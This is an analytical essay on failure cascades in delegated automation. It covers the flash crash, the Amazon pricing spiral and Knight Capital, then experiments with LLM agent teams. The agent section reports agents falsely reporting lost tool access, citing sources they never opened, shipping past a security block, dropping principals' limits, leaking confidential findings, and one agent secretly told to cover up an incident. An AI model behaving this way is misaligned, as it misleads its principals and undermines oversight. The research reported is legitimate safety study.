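On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, prices in US stock markets collapsed and largely recovered in just over half an hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated together and published a joint report, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's main findings and adds an analysis of every trade in the market where, according to the report, the trouble began.

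Traders in that market buy and sell E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. They use them to bet on the whole stock market or to insure against a fall. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the Dow Jones index was already down about 2.5 per cent by 2:30 p.m. in New York that day, and the waiting buy orders for E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion.

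At 2:32 a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It delegated the sale to an automated program, which aimed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume. The instructions included no minimum price or duration.

Such a rule slows the sale when few people are trading, which can look cautious. It treats trading volume as a measure of how much the market can absorb, and volume was a poor guide that afternoon.

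The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell constantly but hold very little at any moment. They also included arbitrageurs, who bought the falling futures and sold the matching shares, spreading the selling to the stock market. As other buyers became scarce, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. The official report found that in 14 seconds shortly before trading stopped, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

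All of this counted as volume, so the program could sell faster even though there were hardly any new buyers. Over the previous three days, trading had averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 a minute under the 9 per cent rule and finished in two hours and 20 minutes. On 6 May it sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, about five times that rate.

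The strength of this loop depends on how often each contract changes hands. Every trade adds 0.09 contracts to the program's target for the next minute. If, for illustration, each contract the program sells changes hands five times within a minute, then each contract sold adds 0.45 contracts to that target. By the formula for a cascade that dies out, the program then sells 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, times as fast as it would in response to other people's trading alone. Above about 11 trades per contract, the loop would sustain itself. The fund had fixed the total at 75,000 contracts, so the loop could speed up the sale but not enlarge it.

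### What the pause did

By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange designed it to act when a run of automatic orders is about to move the price more than 6 index points because there are too few waiting orders to match them. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Trading resumed with an auction like the one that opens each day. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level.

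After the pause, the fund's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell and kept selling them under the same instruction. The pause lasted five seconds, a twelfth of the minute over which the program measured volume, so it can hardly have slowed the program much. It seems to have worked mainly by letting buyers return before the next sale pushed the price down again. Once they were back, the market absorbed more contracts from the program than it had during the fall.

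The pause also covered only E-mini futures. These all trade on a single exchange, so one company could stop every trade, but US shares trade on many exchanges. Sellers of individual shares still found few buyers after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices.

Many of these trades came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which trigger an automatic sale once a price falls to a set level. A simple stop-loss order is a small delegation to a broker and, like the fund's delegation, sets no minimum price. Investors who had no dealings with the fund could lose more than half the value of a holding in a few minutes.

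CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, responded by urging regulators to require similar pauses and uniform price limits across all linked markets. It also wanted an end to stub quotes, placeholder prices as low as a penny at which some automatic orders can end up trading. A pause requires someone who runs the trading venue, and when there are several venues, their operators need to agree on when to stop.

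### The dispute over where it started

If the official account is right, the first error was in the fund's instruction, and a price limit or a minimum duration would probably have prevented the worst of the fall. But Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the regulators, did not read the report as blaming the fund alone. In *Crash Cart*, he concluded that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to bad news from Europe, high volatility and a shortage of buyers before the sale began.

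CME Group defended the sale as a legitimate hedge, consistent with normal market practice. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume of 5.7 million. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. The last point agrees with the official figures, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold when trading stopped.

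The program's small share of volume in the steepest minutes is weak evidence that it had little effect. Its target was 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled within a minute, its sales made up only 4.5 per cent of the new volume. Much of the volume also came from traders who resold contracts soon after buying them. Kirilenko and colleagues looked separately at investors who ended the day with a substantially larger or smaller position. While prices were falling, the sellers in this group sold 33,944 more contracts than the buyers in it bought. The fund's program sold about 35,000 over the same minutes. Without the program, sales and purchases in this group would have roughly balanced, provided everyone else had behaved the same way.

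CME Group also had a commercial interest in finding that its own market was not to blame. When the case against the trader Navinder Sarao became public, CME Group (2015) said it had concluded, "along with regulators", that futures had not caused the crash. That claim is hard to reconcile with an official account that begins with a sale of futures.

Its claim about normal practice deserves more weight. If many institutions gave their programs instructions without a price limit, the crash resembles the common-flaw version of the heater cascade, and fixing only this fund's instructions would have done little to prevent another crash.

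Researchers disagree about how the program sold. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the fund never submitted orders priced to trade at once, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. If so, the program's orders waited for buyers, which makes it harder to explain how they pushed prices down. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found instead that half of its sell orders were market orders, which accept the best price available.

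High-frequency traders were the other obvious suspects. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, out of more than 15,000, by their heavy trading and small holdings. They compared how these accounts' holdings moved with prices, second by second, during the fall and over the previous three days. The relationship did not change for the 16 accounts, but it did for slower firms that also made a business of buying and reselling. The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they were unlikely to absorb a sale of 75,000.

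These results suggest that the fast traders' programs did not malfunction. They behaved on 6 May much as they had on 3 May, presumably as their owners wanted. Even so, the 16 accounts sold off about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while prices fell further. Keeping its holdings small protects a trading firm from large losses, but the firm has to sell to do so, which adds to the selling when almost nobody else is buying. This part of the crash looks like the no-flaw version of the heater cascade, in which every system does what its owner wants.

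The study cannot show how much the fast traders contributed because prices and holdings affect each other. The regulators' staff based part of the official report on an early version of the study, so the study is not an independent check on the report.

Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' home near London and deliberately engaged in spoofing, which means trying to mislead other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. The CFTC (2015) alleged that he used a program to crowd the market with sell orders, which at times made up as much as 40 per cent of the total. The price fell, he traded on the movement, and the price typically rebounded when he switched the program off. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported that the charges included contributing to the flash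 crash.

If Sarao's orders helped to start the crash, it began partly with misuse. His own delegation had no flaw in serving him, since he admitted to earning $12.8 million over five years, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Navinder Sarao pleads guilty to spoofing and wire fraud* (2016). Any flaw would lie with the traders he deceived, whose programs treated every waiting order as a genuine offer to sell, a comprehension flaw much like the purchasing agent's trust in its sales feed.

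The guilty plea does not rule out the fund's sale as a cause. A court establishes what a defendant did and intended, not how far he moved the market. MLex's *Flash crash trader pleads guilty, agrees to $38 million fine* (2016) reported that the CFTC accused him of manipulating E-minis on at least 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014. Only one of those days is known for a flash crash, so spoofing alone was evidently not enough to produce one. The two explanations are also compatible, because false orders could have frightened off buyers and left the market less able to absorb a large sale.

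### A $23.7 million book about flies

The Amazon case is small enough to work out completely. In the spring of 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he watched the two new copies and inferred the sellers' rules from their prices. The sellers traded as profnath and bordeebook, and each apparently used a program that took the other's price as its starting point:

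- profnath's price = 0.9983 × bordeebook's price
- bordeebook's price = 1.270589 × profnath's price

The programs completed about one round a day. Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so after n rounds a starting price P became P × 1.268ⁿ. For example, a book that started at $100 would pass $23 million in the 52nd round, after about seven and a half weeks. Eisen's figures follow the formula closely. He recorded a price of $3,536,675.57 early on, and eight rounds from that price give a figure within $50 of the highest he saw, $23,698,655.93.

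Neither pricing rule would have kept raising prices on its own. If a person had fixed bordeebook's price at $100, profnath's program would have charged $99.83 and stayed there, and if a person had fixed profnath's price at $100, bordeebook's program would have charged $127.06. Prices climb only when the product of the two factors is above 1, so with profnath undercutting at this rate, bordeebook's mark-up had to be more than about 0.17 per cent. If both sellers had used profnath's factor, their prices would have fallen slowly.

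Both rules had a plausible purpose. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a margin. He could not confirm this from the prices alone.

In this case each program read a correct price and applied its rule correctly, whereas the heater cascade began with a wrong sales figure. The flaw was that neither seller set a maximum price. A maximum set by either one would have ended the climb, so both omissions pass the but-for test, and there is no good reason to call one of them the initiating flaw. Two careless delegations can also produce a runaway result even if each looks harmless when its owner tests it against a fixed price.

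The sellers' systems were loosely coupled, unlike those in the flash crash. Either seller had most of a day between steps to intervene, but that time was useful only if somebody was watching, and for weeks nobody seems to have looked. The damage was slight because a buyer could ignore the new copies and pay $35.54 for a used one.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed. Bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, still 1.27 times as much, so at least one of the programs was apparently running as before. If profnath had also gone back to its old rule, the price would have passed $1 million again in less than six weeks. Resetting the price stopped the climb but would not have prevented another unless one of the rules also changed.

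### A severe flaw that stayed mostly with its owner

Knight Capital was a US broker that generally accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 an error in its software cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the error from inside the firm, so it is a better record of the flaw that started the accident than exists for either of the other cases.

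Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 the firm installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS. A technician missed the eighth, and no one checked the installation. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the signal correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered when they had been filled.

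SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74.

Delegation requires the ability to instruct, understand and control a system, and Knight failed at all three. The instruction was wrong because one server had the wrong code, and Knight's staff did not understand what the old code would do. Control was the weakest of the three. An internal system sent 97 emails naming the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the mistaken trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers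 run Power Peg too.

The error reached other firms. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades by volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Some traders paid more than they otherwise would have and others got a better price, so other traders gained part of what Knight lost. But the market as a whole did not collapse as it had in 2010. The size of the sales alone does not explain the difference, because Knight's mistaken sales exceeded the $1.9 billion of futures that the fund sold before the pause.

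The SEC was investigating Knight's safeguards and did not analyse why the damage didn't spread further, but its figures suggest some reasons. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in almost equal amounts, so its orders did not push the whole market in one direction. The fund's sale did, and it took place in the E-mini, which Kirilenko and colleagues describe as contributing more than any other US index product to setting stock prices. When the E-mini fell, arbitrageurs had a direct reason to sell hundreds of stocks, which spread the fall. A strange price for one of Knight's 154 stocks implied much less about the prices of other stocks.

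The receiving systems probably responded differently as well. If an error pushes a price too high, other traders can profit by selling, which pulls the price back. In the flash crash, many of the traders who might have corrected the price had withdrawn, and resale among the rest made the original seller sell faster. Knight's error would have spread in the same way only if other firms' programs had responded to its orders with more buying or selling in the same direction. Nothing in the SEC's findings indicates that they did on a large scale.

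Knight could also bear most of the loss, but only barely. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that Knight came to the edge of bankruptcy. A smaller broker with the same faulty server might have been unable to pay for its trades, and some of the loss could have moved to other firms. Finally, the flaw and the means of stopping it both belonged to Knight, so its staff could disconnect SMARS without anyone else's agreement, although they took 45 minutes to stop the orders.

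Knight's case passes the but-for test for an accident more clearly than the other two. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident. An SEC rule already required brokers to control such risks, and the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under that rule.

### What separated the cases

| | Flash crash | Amazon book | Knight Capital |
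|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating flaw | Disputed: the fund's instruction, other traders' trust in false orders, or none | Two pricing rules with no maximum | Old code on one of eight servers |
| Channel between owners | Trades and prices in linked markets | Public price listings | Share prices |
| Amplifier | Resale raised volume, and volume sped up the fund's program | Each program's use of the other's price | Knight's own program, which kept repeating completed orders |
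| What stopped it | A five-second pause in futures and the return of buyers | A reset of one seller's price | Knight stopped its own orders |
| Who could have acted | The fund, the exchanges and their regulators | Either seller, or Amazon | Knight |

The severity of the initial flaw is a poor guide to how far a failure spreads. Knight's engineering was by far the worst, but its failure had limited effects on others. The fund's instruction was arguably ordinary, yet investors who had never heard of the fund lost money. It mattered more whether other owners' systems responded to each output in a way that produced more of the same, as they did in the flash crash and the Amazon case. At Knight, the amplification happened inside the firm, so a limit on its own program would have been enough to contain the failure.

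The amplifier's position also affects who can find the flaw. Knight could have found its faulty server by inspecting its own equipment. Profnath could not have found the problem by inspecting its own rule, because the growth came from a number in someone else's program. The fund could see that its instruction had no price limit, but it could not see how many times the fast traders would resell each contract.

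### Flaws that came to nothing

Investigators wrote these reports because something spectacular had happened. Nobody keeps a similar record of large sales without a price limit that caused no crash, or of pricing rules that reacted to each other for two days until one seller sold its copy. The chance that a given flaw becomes a cascade is therefore unknown. Suppose that instructions like the fund's produce one crash in ten years. The same case report could reflect a chance of 1 in 200 per instruction, if institutions give 20 such instructions a year, or 1 in 20,000, if they give 2,000.

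Kirilenko and colleagues compared 6 May with the three days before it, which is better than studying the crash alone. But none of those days included a known sale of the same kind, so the comparison shows how traders normally behave but not how often such a sale does harm.

A few minor failures are on record. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight left test data in a live system after a weekend exercise, and the system used the data to quote prices when trading began on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, but it changed only that system and did not look more broadly at how it prevented mistaken orders. In September 2010, four months after the flash crash, test orders entered the live energy and metals markets on CME's trading platform for six minutes. The four-sentence public statement from CME Group (2010) mentioned no wider disruption. Eisen thought it impossible that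 his laboratory had happened to find the only upward price spiral of its kind.

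## Experiments that trace errors between AI agents

Agents built on language models can question what they receive, unlike the programs in the flash crash and the Amazon case. Researchers test whether they do by recording the messages in a group of agents and following an error from one agent to the next.

### Agents that work for different principals

Most of these experiments use a team of agents with a single owner. Shekkizhar and colleagues instead gave each agent a separate owner, which is closer to what happens in a cascade. Every agent ran in an isolated computing environment with private instructions, documents, passwords and tools, and could message the others only through a central hub. The agents ran on commercial software (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor) with recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

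The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios in eight families. In four families the principals want the same thing, as when several agents prepare a legal document or update customer records. In two others, which cover software releases and security incidents, the principals share a task but have different incentives. In the last two, which cover commerce and contract negotiation, they compete.

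The researchers scored each run at three layers. The first is what the computing environment recorded, such as which tools an agent used and which files it changed. The second is whether the finished product was correct. The third is how each agent behaved in its messages, for instance whether it revealed its principal's secrets or falsely claimed to have done something. Scoring the third layer often requires records from the first. If an agent reports that a document is missing, the researchers can verify the claim only by checking the logs.

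The researchers derived 20 kinds of failure from these records. The most important for cascades is the missing check mentioned earlier. No agent in any run went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents did sometimes repeat a calculation, and one buyer's agent and one seller's agent compared their contract terms line by line before filing them. But such checks do not catch a false starting figure, since an agent can multiply 20,000 heaters by the right price without checking whether anyone needs that many.

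Even agents that noticed a contradiction often failed to act on it. In one security scenario, the lead agent had private instructions to cover up what had happened, and it isolated the wrong server. An analyst's agent found the right one and objected, but then entered the wrong server in its own final record. In a software release scenario, a security agent filed a decision to block the release because it could not rule out a malicious component. The system did not make that decision binding, and the release agent shipped the software anyway.

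Agents also lost limits when they handed tasks on. Shekkizhar and colleagues use the term "scope distortion" for cases where an agent drops, narrows or broadens a price ceiling, a renewal cap or a requirement for approval. In a closely related failure, a coordinating agent asked a legal agent to rule on a customer discount and received an approval with conditions, including a 12-month maximum on price protection. The coordinating agent never forwarded the ruling to the agent that kept the customer database, so the final record lacked the conditions. The retailer in the heater example never set a limit, but these cases show that a limit can be lost at the second or third handover even when a principal has set one.

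Another failure is lost provenance, where nobody can trace a filed action back to the instruction that authorised it. Factual claims can lose their origins too. One coordinating agent filed an answer based on "four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", although it had opened none of them and knew of them only from its peers. The answer was right, but an agent that counts reports without knowing where they came from can mistake one source, repeated by several peers, for several sources.

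These results show what kinds of failure occur, but Shekkizhar and colleagues say they do not show how often. The researchers built the scenarios to expose failures, gave some agents secret instructions to mislead the others, and relied partly on automated tagging of the logs. Each brand of software also ran only models suited to it, so the study cannot fully separate the model's effect from the software's.

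### How a false report of "no access" spreads

One task asked a group of agents who had won the 2026 World Cup final, which took place after the models' training data ended. Only one agent, an analyst running on Cursor, could reach the internet. Another agent had to file the answer. The error then developed as follows:

1. The analyst tried its built-in tool for opening web pages twice, and its security settings refused both attempts. It did not try the command line.
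2. It told the filing agent that its search tools were not usable, and suggested asking two other agents.
3. Those agents really had no access, so their honest answers could only support the analyst's false one.
4. The team scored zero.

In another run of the task, an analyst running on Codex had the access and used the command line to find that Spain had beaten Argentina 1–0, and the team got full marks. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that a false report of this kind can become the whole group's consensus, after which no agent tries again.

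In another recorded run, no agent had access. Two agents reported failed attempts, and the filing agent correctly concluded that two independent checks had given the same result. Its reasoning would have been just as convincing if one of the agents had been mistaken about itself, so reading the messages more carefully would not have distinguished the two cases. The filing agent would have had to test the claim, for instance by asking the analyst to open a known page in a different way.

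The error began when the analyst misjudged what it could do, and the other agents' trust in it was enough to spread the error. All the agents were working toward the right answer, whereas in a market a seller's agent could profit from falsely claiming to have no stock. In one such case from the study, a shopper's agent noticed that a merchant's claim of scarcity contradicted a public shipping list. It pressed the merchant without success and gave up the purchase, although the merchant had 40 units and the shopper wanted eight.

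### What a team's score hides

A single score for the whole group hides many of these failures. In one legal scenario, an agent reported that the text of a zoning law "was not furnished". The only other agent in the scenario had the text, but the first agent never asked for it. The report still scored 0.91 out of 1. Across the legal scenarios, replacing the lead agent changed the scores, while replacing the specialists raised about as many scores as it lowered.

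A perfect score can coincide with harm to one of the principals. In a dispute over a service failure, the vendor's agent and the client's agent both filed a $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks. But the vendor's agent had revealed confidential findings about the causes of the failure, and received 4 out of 10 for its conduct.

The same problem exists in teams with one owner. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged messages between agents. In one set of tests, every run succeeded, but in 97.2 per cent of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence. A firm that checked only the results would not have detected these near misses.

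### Planting a single error

Hammond and colleagues (2025) reported an experiment on older models in which errors built up without any faulty agent. A language model rewrote news articles repeatedly, and the share of correct answers to questions about the articles fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. If the rate of loss was constant, each rewrite destroyed about 6 per cent of the correct answers that remained, a loss that might pass unnoticed in a single step.

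Other experiments planted errors so that researchers knew where each one began. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues made one agent in a team unreliable and measured how much worse the team performed. In some runs they rewrote the agent's role description so that it would make subtle mistakes while appearing to do its job. In others they intercepted its messages and, by default, put errors into a fifth of the lines. The teams had two to five agents and ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

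Performance fell by 22.6 per cent in writing code but only 4.7 per cent in translation, where a small mistake is less likely to ruin the result. Code that ran but did the wrong thing did more harm than code with syntax errors, which agents spotted more easily. The heater order resembles the code that ran, because its format is valid and only its meaning is wrong.

When Huang and colleagues increased the share of faulty lines in each message from 40 to 60 per cent, three of the six teams did better, because the errors became obvious enough for other agents to ask for corrections. In a few cases a planted error improved the final result, because the agent that fixed it also fixed an older mistake nearby. But a comment in the code saying that a bug had been fixed could lead agents in all six teams to accept code that was still wrong, even though they had the code in front of them.

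Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how readily one false claim passes from agent to agent. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output stated the claim or depended on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it. They then fitted a model with two main quantities. One, β, is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round of messages. The other, δ, is the chance that an agent drops the claim again. If m of an agent's sources hold the claim, its chance of adopting it in the next round is

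1 − (1 − β)^m

In teams where agents exchanged messages freely, β was 0.37. At that rate, an agent with three sources that hold a false claim has a 75 per cent chance of adopting it in a single round. β was 0.67 in teams organised around a central agent and as high as 0.92 in layered teams. The estimates of δ never exceeded 0.025, so agents almost never gave up a false claim. This explains why, even in the teams with the lowest β, 98 per cent of agents held the claim at the end.

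These values are well above the chances of 0.15 to 0.25 in the earlier branching example, but the two sets are not directly comparable. Agents in a team read each other's work over several rounds because their job is to build on it. Firms in a market see less of each other's work, and a supplier's agent may have no reason to adopt a retailer's mistaken view of the weather.

Attackers can also write inputs that agents copy and pass on, so that a single planted message spreads through a network without further help.

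### Why the best arrangement differs between studies

Several studies have compared ways of connecting agents, and their rankings conflict.

| Study | Source of the errors | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One faulty agent | Hierarchical: performance fell by 5.5% | Linear: performance fell by 23.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Lost, delayed, incomplete or altered messages | Flat: 53.0% of tasks succeeded | Hierarchical and sequential: 3.2% and 3.3% succeeded |
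| Xie and colleagues | One false claim | Layered with sideways links: 82% of agents adopted it | Central hub: all agents adopted it |

Huang and colleagues ranked hierarchies first and flat teams second, with flat teams' performance dropping by 10.5 per cent. Zhou and colleagues found that flat teams did far better than hierarchies, which did no better than simple chains. Their tests were also much larger than Huang's, with more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, using one DeepSeek model and two Qwen models.

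The main reason seems to be that the two groups use the same words for different designs. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, an agent at the top compares several agents' answers to the same question. In Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy, a supervisor receives evidence from one worker through one channel. Their flat team is a chain in which the worker's evidence also goes directly to the agent that makes the final decision.

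This extra line accounts for almost all of the flat team's advantage. When a fault destroyed the last message in the chain, the line still delivered the evidence, and the success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than in the other arrangements. When the fault altered that message, the gain was about 42 points. When the fault occurred before the extra line branched off, the gain was less than one point. In both studies, the better design gives the deciding agent a second version of the information that the error has not affected. This is an inference, and Huang and colleagues tested only two teams of each type, which also differed in their prompts and number of agents.

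Zhou and colleagues counted some tasks as successful only if both the answer and the evidence were correct, so a success rate of 3 per cent does not mean that 97 per cent of the answers were wrong. In one failed run, the answer was right, but the agent that should have verified it had accepted a message with three pieces of evidence missing.

A central agent can spread errors or stop them, depending on whether it checks what it receives. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a claim that reached the central agent reached every other agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, found a benefit from central agents that review their helpers' work. The researchers planted no errors in their tests, which compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic,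 in 260 combinations.

Kim and colleagues reported that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times in teams with a central reviewer. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. The independent agents never exchanged messages, so errors could not pass from one to another and instead went unfiltered into the combined answer.

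The difference in actual failures was much smaller. On average, single agents failed 53.4 per cent of tasks, centrally reviewed teams 53.7 per cent and independent teams 63.0 per cent, about 1.2 times the rate for single agents. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, their measure of amplification was not a statistically significant predictor of performance on its own.

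The task affected performance more than the arrangement of the agents did. Compared with a single agent, a centrally reviewed team did 81 per cent better on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and 50 per cent worse on a planning game in which every step depends on the last. Each step in the heater cascade also depends on the last. But Kim and colleagues attribute the drop in performance mainly to the effort agents spent on coordination, so the result is not direct evidence that errors spread further in such chains.

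This research offers design advice for a team of agents with one owner. Nobody designs a market, but a firm in one can still look for a second source to check its information against. If the heater supplier asked its customers for their shop sales, it could detect stockpiling but not the retailer's original mistake, because the false demand came from the sales data themselves.

### Checks and their cost

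Agents that do not check what other agents send unprompted often do so competently when told to. Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. The Challenger adds to every agent's instructions, allowing each agent to dispute what others send. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads and corrects all messages. They tested both in a three-agent programming team.

| Protection | Problems solved with no planted fault | With a rewritten, faulty agent | With errors put into messages |
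|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Challenger | 74.6% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Inspector | 76.4% | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 76.8% | 75.0% | 73.8% |

The two remedies together recovered 96.4 per cent of the loss from the rewritten agent, and they did not reduce performance when there was no fault. The Challenger alone recovered most of it, which suggests that the agents were already able to find the errors. However, a reviewer can find errors in code by reading the code, whereas the supplier's agent cannot learn what a retailer's customers want by reading the retailer's order.

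An agent that receives an incomplete message needs fresh evidence, because another copy of the message would contain the same error. Zhou and colleagues had agents check whether a message contained the evidence it should, and fetch the evidence again if it did not. With incomplete messages, success rose from 55.6 to 100 per cent in their main test. On a set of Reddit tasks, it rose from 44.4 to 77.8 per cent, the same rate as without any fault.

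The check works only if good evidence can still reach the agents. It rescued all 18 runs of a simple chain when the fault affected only the first delivery, but none when the fault also affected the repeat delivery. A team with an extra line withstood both of these faults, but it failed every time the fault reached all its sources. The check would fail in the same way if a broken sales feed supplied every agent in a market.

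Fetching the evidence again in every run added only two network requests. Waiting until a check failed avoided both requests when there was no fault, which cut the total in the simple chain from about 13 to 11.

Duplicate channels are less useful against faulty messages that look normal. Among the failures for which Zhou and colleagues had complete records, 20.7 per cent were silent, meaning they gave no warning at the time, and the share rose to 76.2 per cent for failures involving incomplete messages. In a matched comparison, adding a duplicate channel reduced failures from 94.6 to 32.1 per cent of runs, but silent failures only from 17.6 to 16.6 per cent. Switching to a better model fixed at most 4.5 per cent of failed runs, whereas switching to the flat arrangement fixed at least 19.3 per cent.

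Xie and colleagues took another approach, adding a provenance layer to the message channel. The layer tracks where each claim came from and intervenes when an error begins to spread. It prevented the false claim from surviving to the end in at least 89 per cent of runs, without changing the team's structure. If the agents belonged to different firms, someone would have to operate the layer and see every firm's messages. A retailer, for example, may not want its supplier to know which sales figures an order is based on.

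Since checking everything takes a lot of work, it helps to know where an error would do the most damage. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to predict this from each agent's behaviour. The researchers run the same task with and without a planted error and compare how much each agent's input and output change. If a change of 1 in the first agent's input changes its output by 0.8, and the second agent passes on half of that change, the model predicts a change of 0.4 in the second agent's output. The full version tracks several kinds of error and how one kind leads to another, then adds up the effects along every path through the team.

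Yu and colleagues tested the method on six arrangements and three Qwen models. The correlation between predicted and measured vulnerability was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that ignored the structure. When they gave reference documents to the agent that the method had singled out, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, and the teams used 16 per cent more tokens (the units of text that models process and users usually pay for). The comparison teams received no documents, so part of the gain comes from having evidence at all rather than from giving it to the right agent.

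In Kim and colleagues' study, full review by a central agent reduced the omission of earlier information to 8.3 per cent, from a baseline between 15.8 and 25.2 per cent. But centrally reviewed teams needed 27.7 reasoning steps per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and succeeded at about a third as many tasks for the same number of tokens.

Agents with different principals can also check each other if the rules of the exchange require it. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, one agent had to deliver a trained AI model and another had to approve its release. Whether or not the second agent suspected a problem, the procedure required it to compare the model's outputs with the expected ones at points the first agent could not predict. The first version failed by a wide margin, and the release went ahead only after a corrected version passed. This works for claims that an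 outsider can test, such as whether two files match, but a test of a retailer's real demand would be harder to design.

### Errors that nobody planted

A planted fault shows what happens once an error exists. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* starts at the other end.

A 2026 study traced each of 95 failed runs by agent teams back to the point where the error entered. The first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps later. Most often, an agent formed a false belief about the task and passed that belief to another agent, which acted on it.

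The errors varied with the team. In one system, CaptainAgent, 39 per cent of the failures began with an invented fact. Another 20 per cent began with a delegation failure, in which the managing agent gave the group the wrong task. In a second system, Magentic-One, only 7 per cent began with an invented fact, but 90 per cent of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, which the agents never used. This agrees with Shekkizhar and colleagues' finding that agents often have the facts that would correct a mistake but draw no conclusion from them.

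Invented facts surfaced after a median of five steps and misread observations after a median of 8.5, though the second figure comes from only ten cases. If the pattern holds, errors that start from something real, as the heater order did, take the most steps to surface.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines only failures, so it cannot show how many errors agents catch. Zhou and colleagues' data give a partial answer for planted faults, since about 10 per cent of the runs in which a fault had visibly affected the team still succeeded. Neither study measures how often errors arise in ordinary use. The danger from false claims that reach 98 per cent of a team depends on whether such claims appear every day or once in ten years.

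The experiments are also small compared with a market. Most involve two to five agents, and in nearly all of them one owner could stop the whole team. The usual harm is a wrong answer or an unfinished task, which ends with the run, and no supplier or bystander loses money. Shekkizhar and colleagues' negotiations come closest to economic damage. In 73 of 175 valid agreements, at least one side could have done better without making the other worse off. But those losses affected only the negotiating parties. An experiment on cascades would need at least one more principal, whose agent acts on the agreement without having taken part in it.

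## What deployed AI agents have done to other people's systems

Companies now let AI agents use the open internet, where nearly every website and server belongs to someone else, and some agents have done things there that their owners did not intend. To tell whether such an incident was part of a cascade, an investigator has to find out what was wrong with the delegation, whether the effects reached another owner's systems, whether a second system then failed as a result, and what ended the incident. Accounts that companies and journalists published in 2025 and 2026 usually contain enough detail to answer the first two questions, but it is harder to establish what the affected systems did next.

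### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

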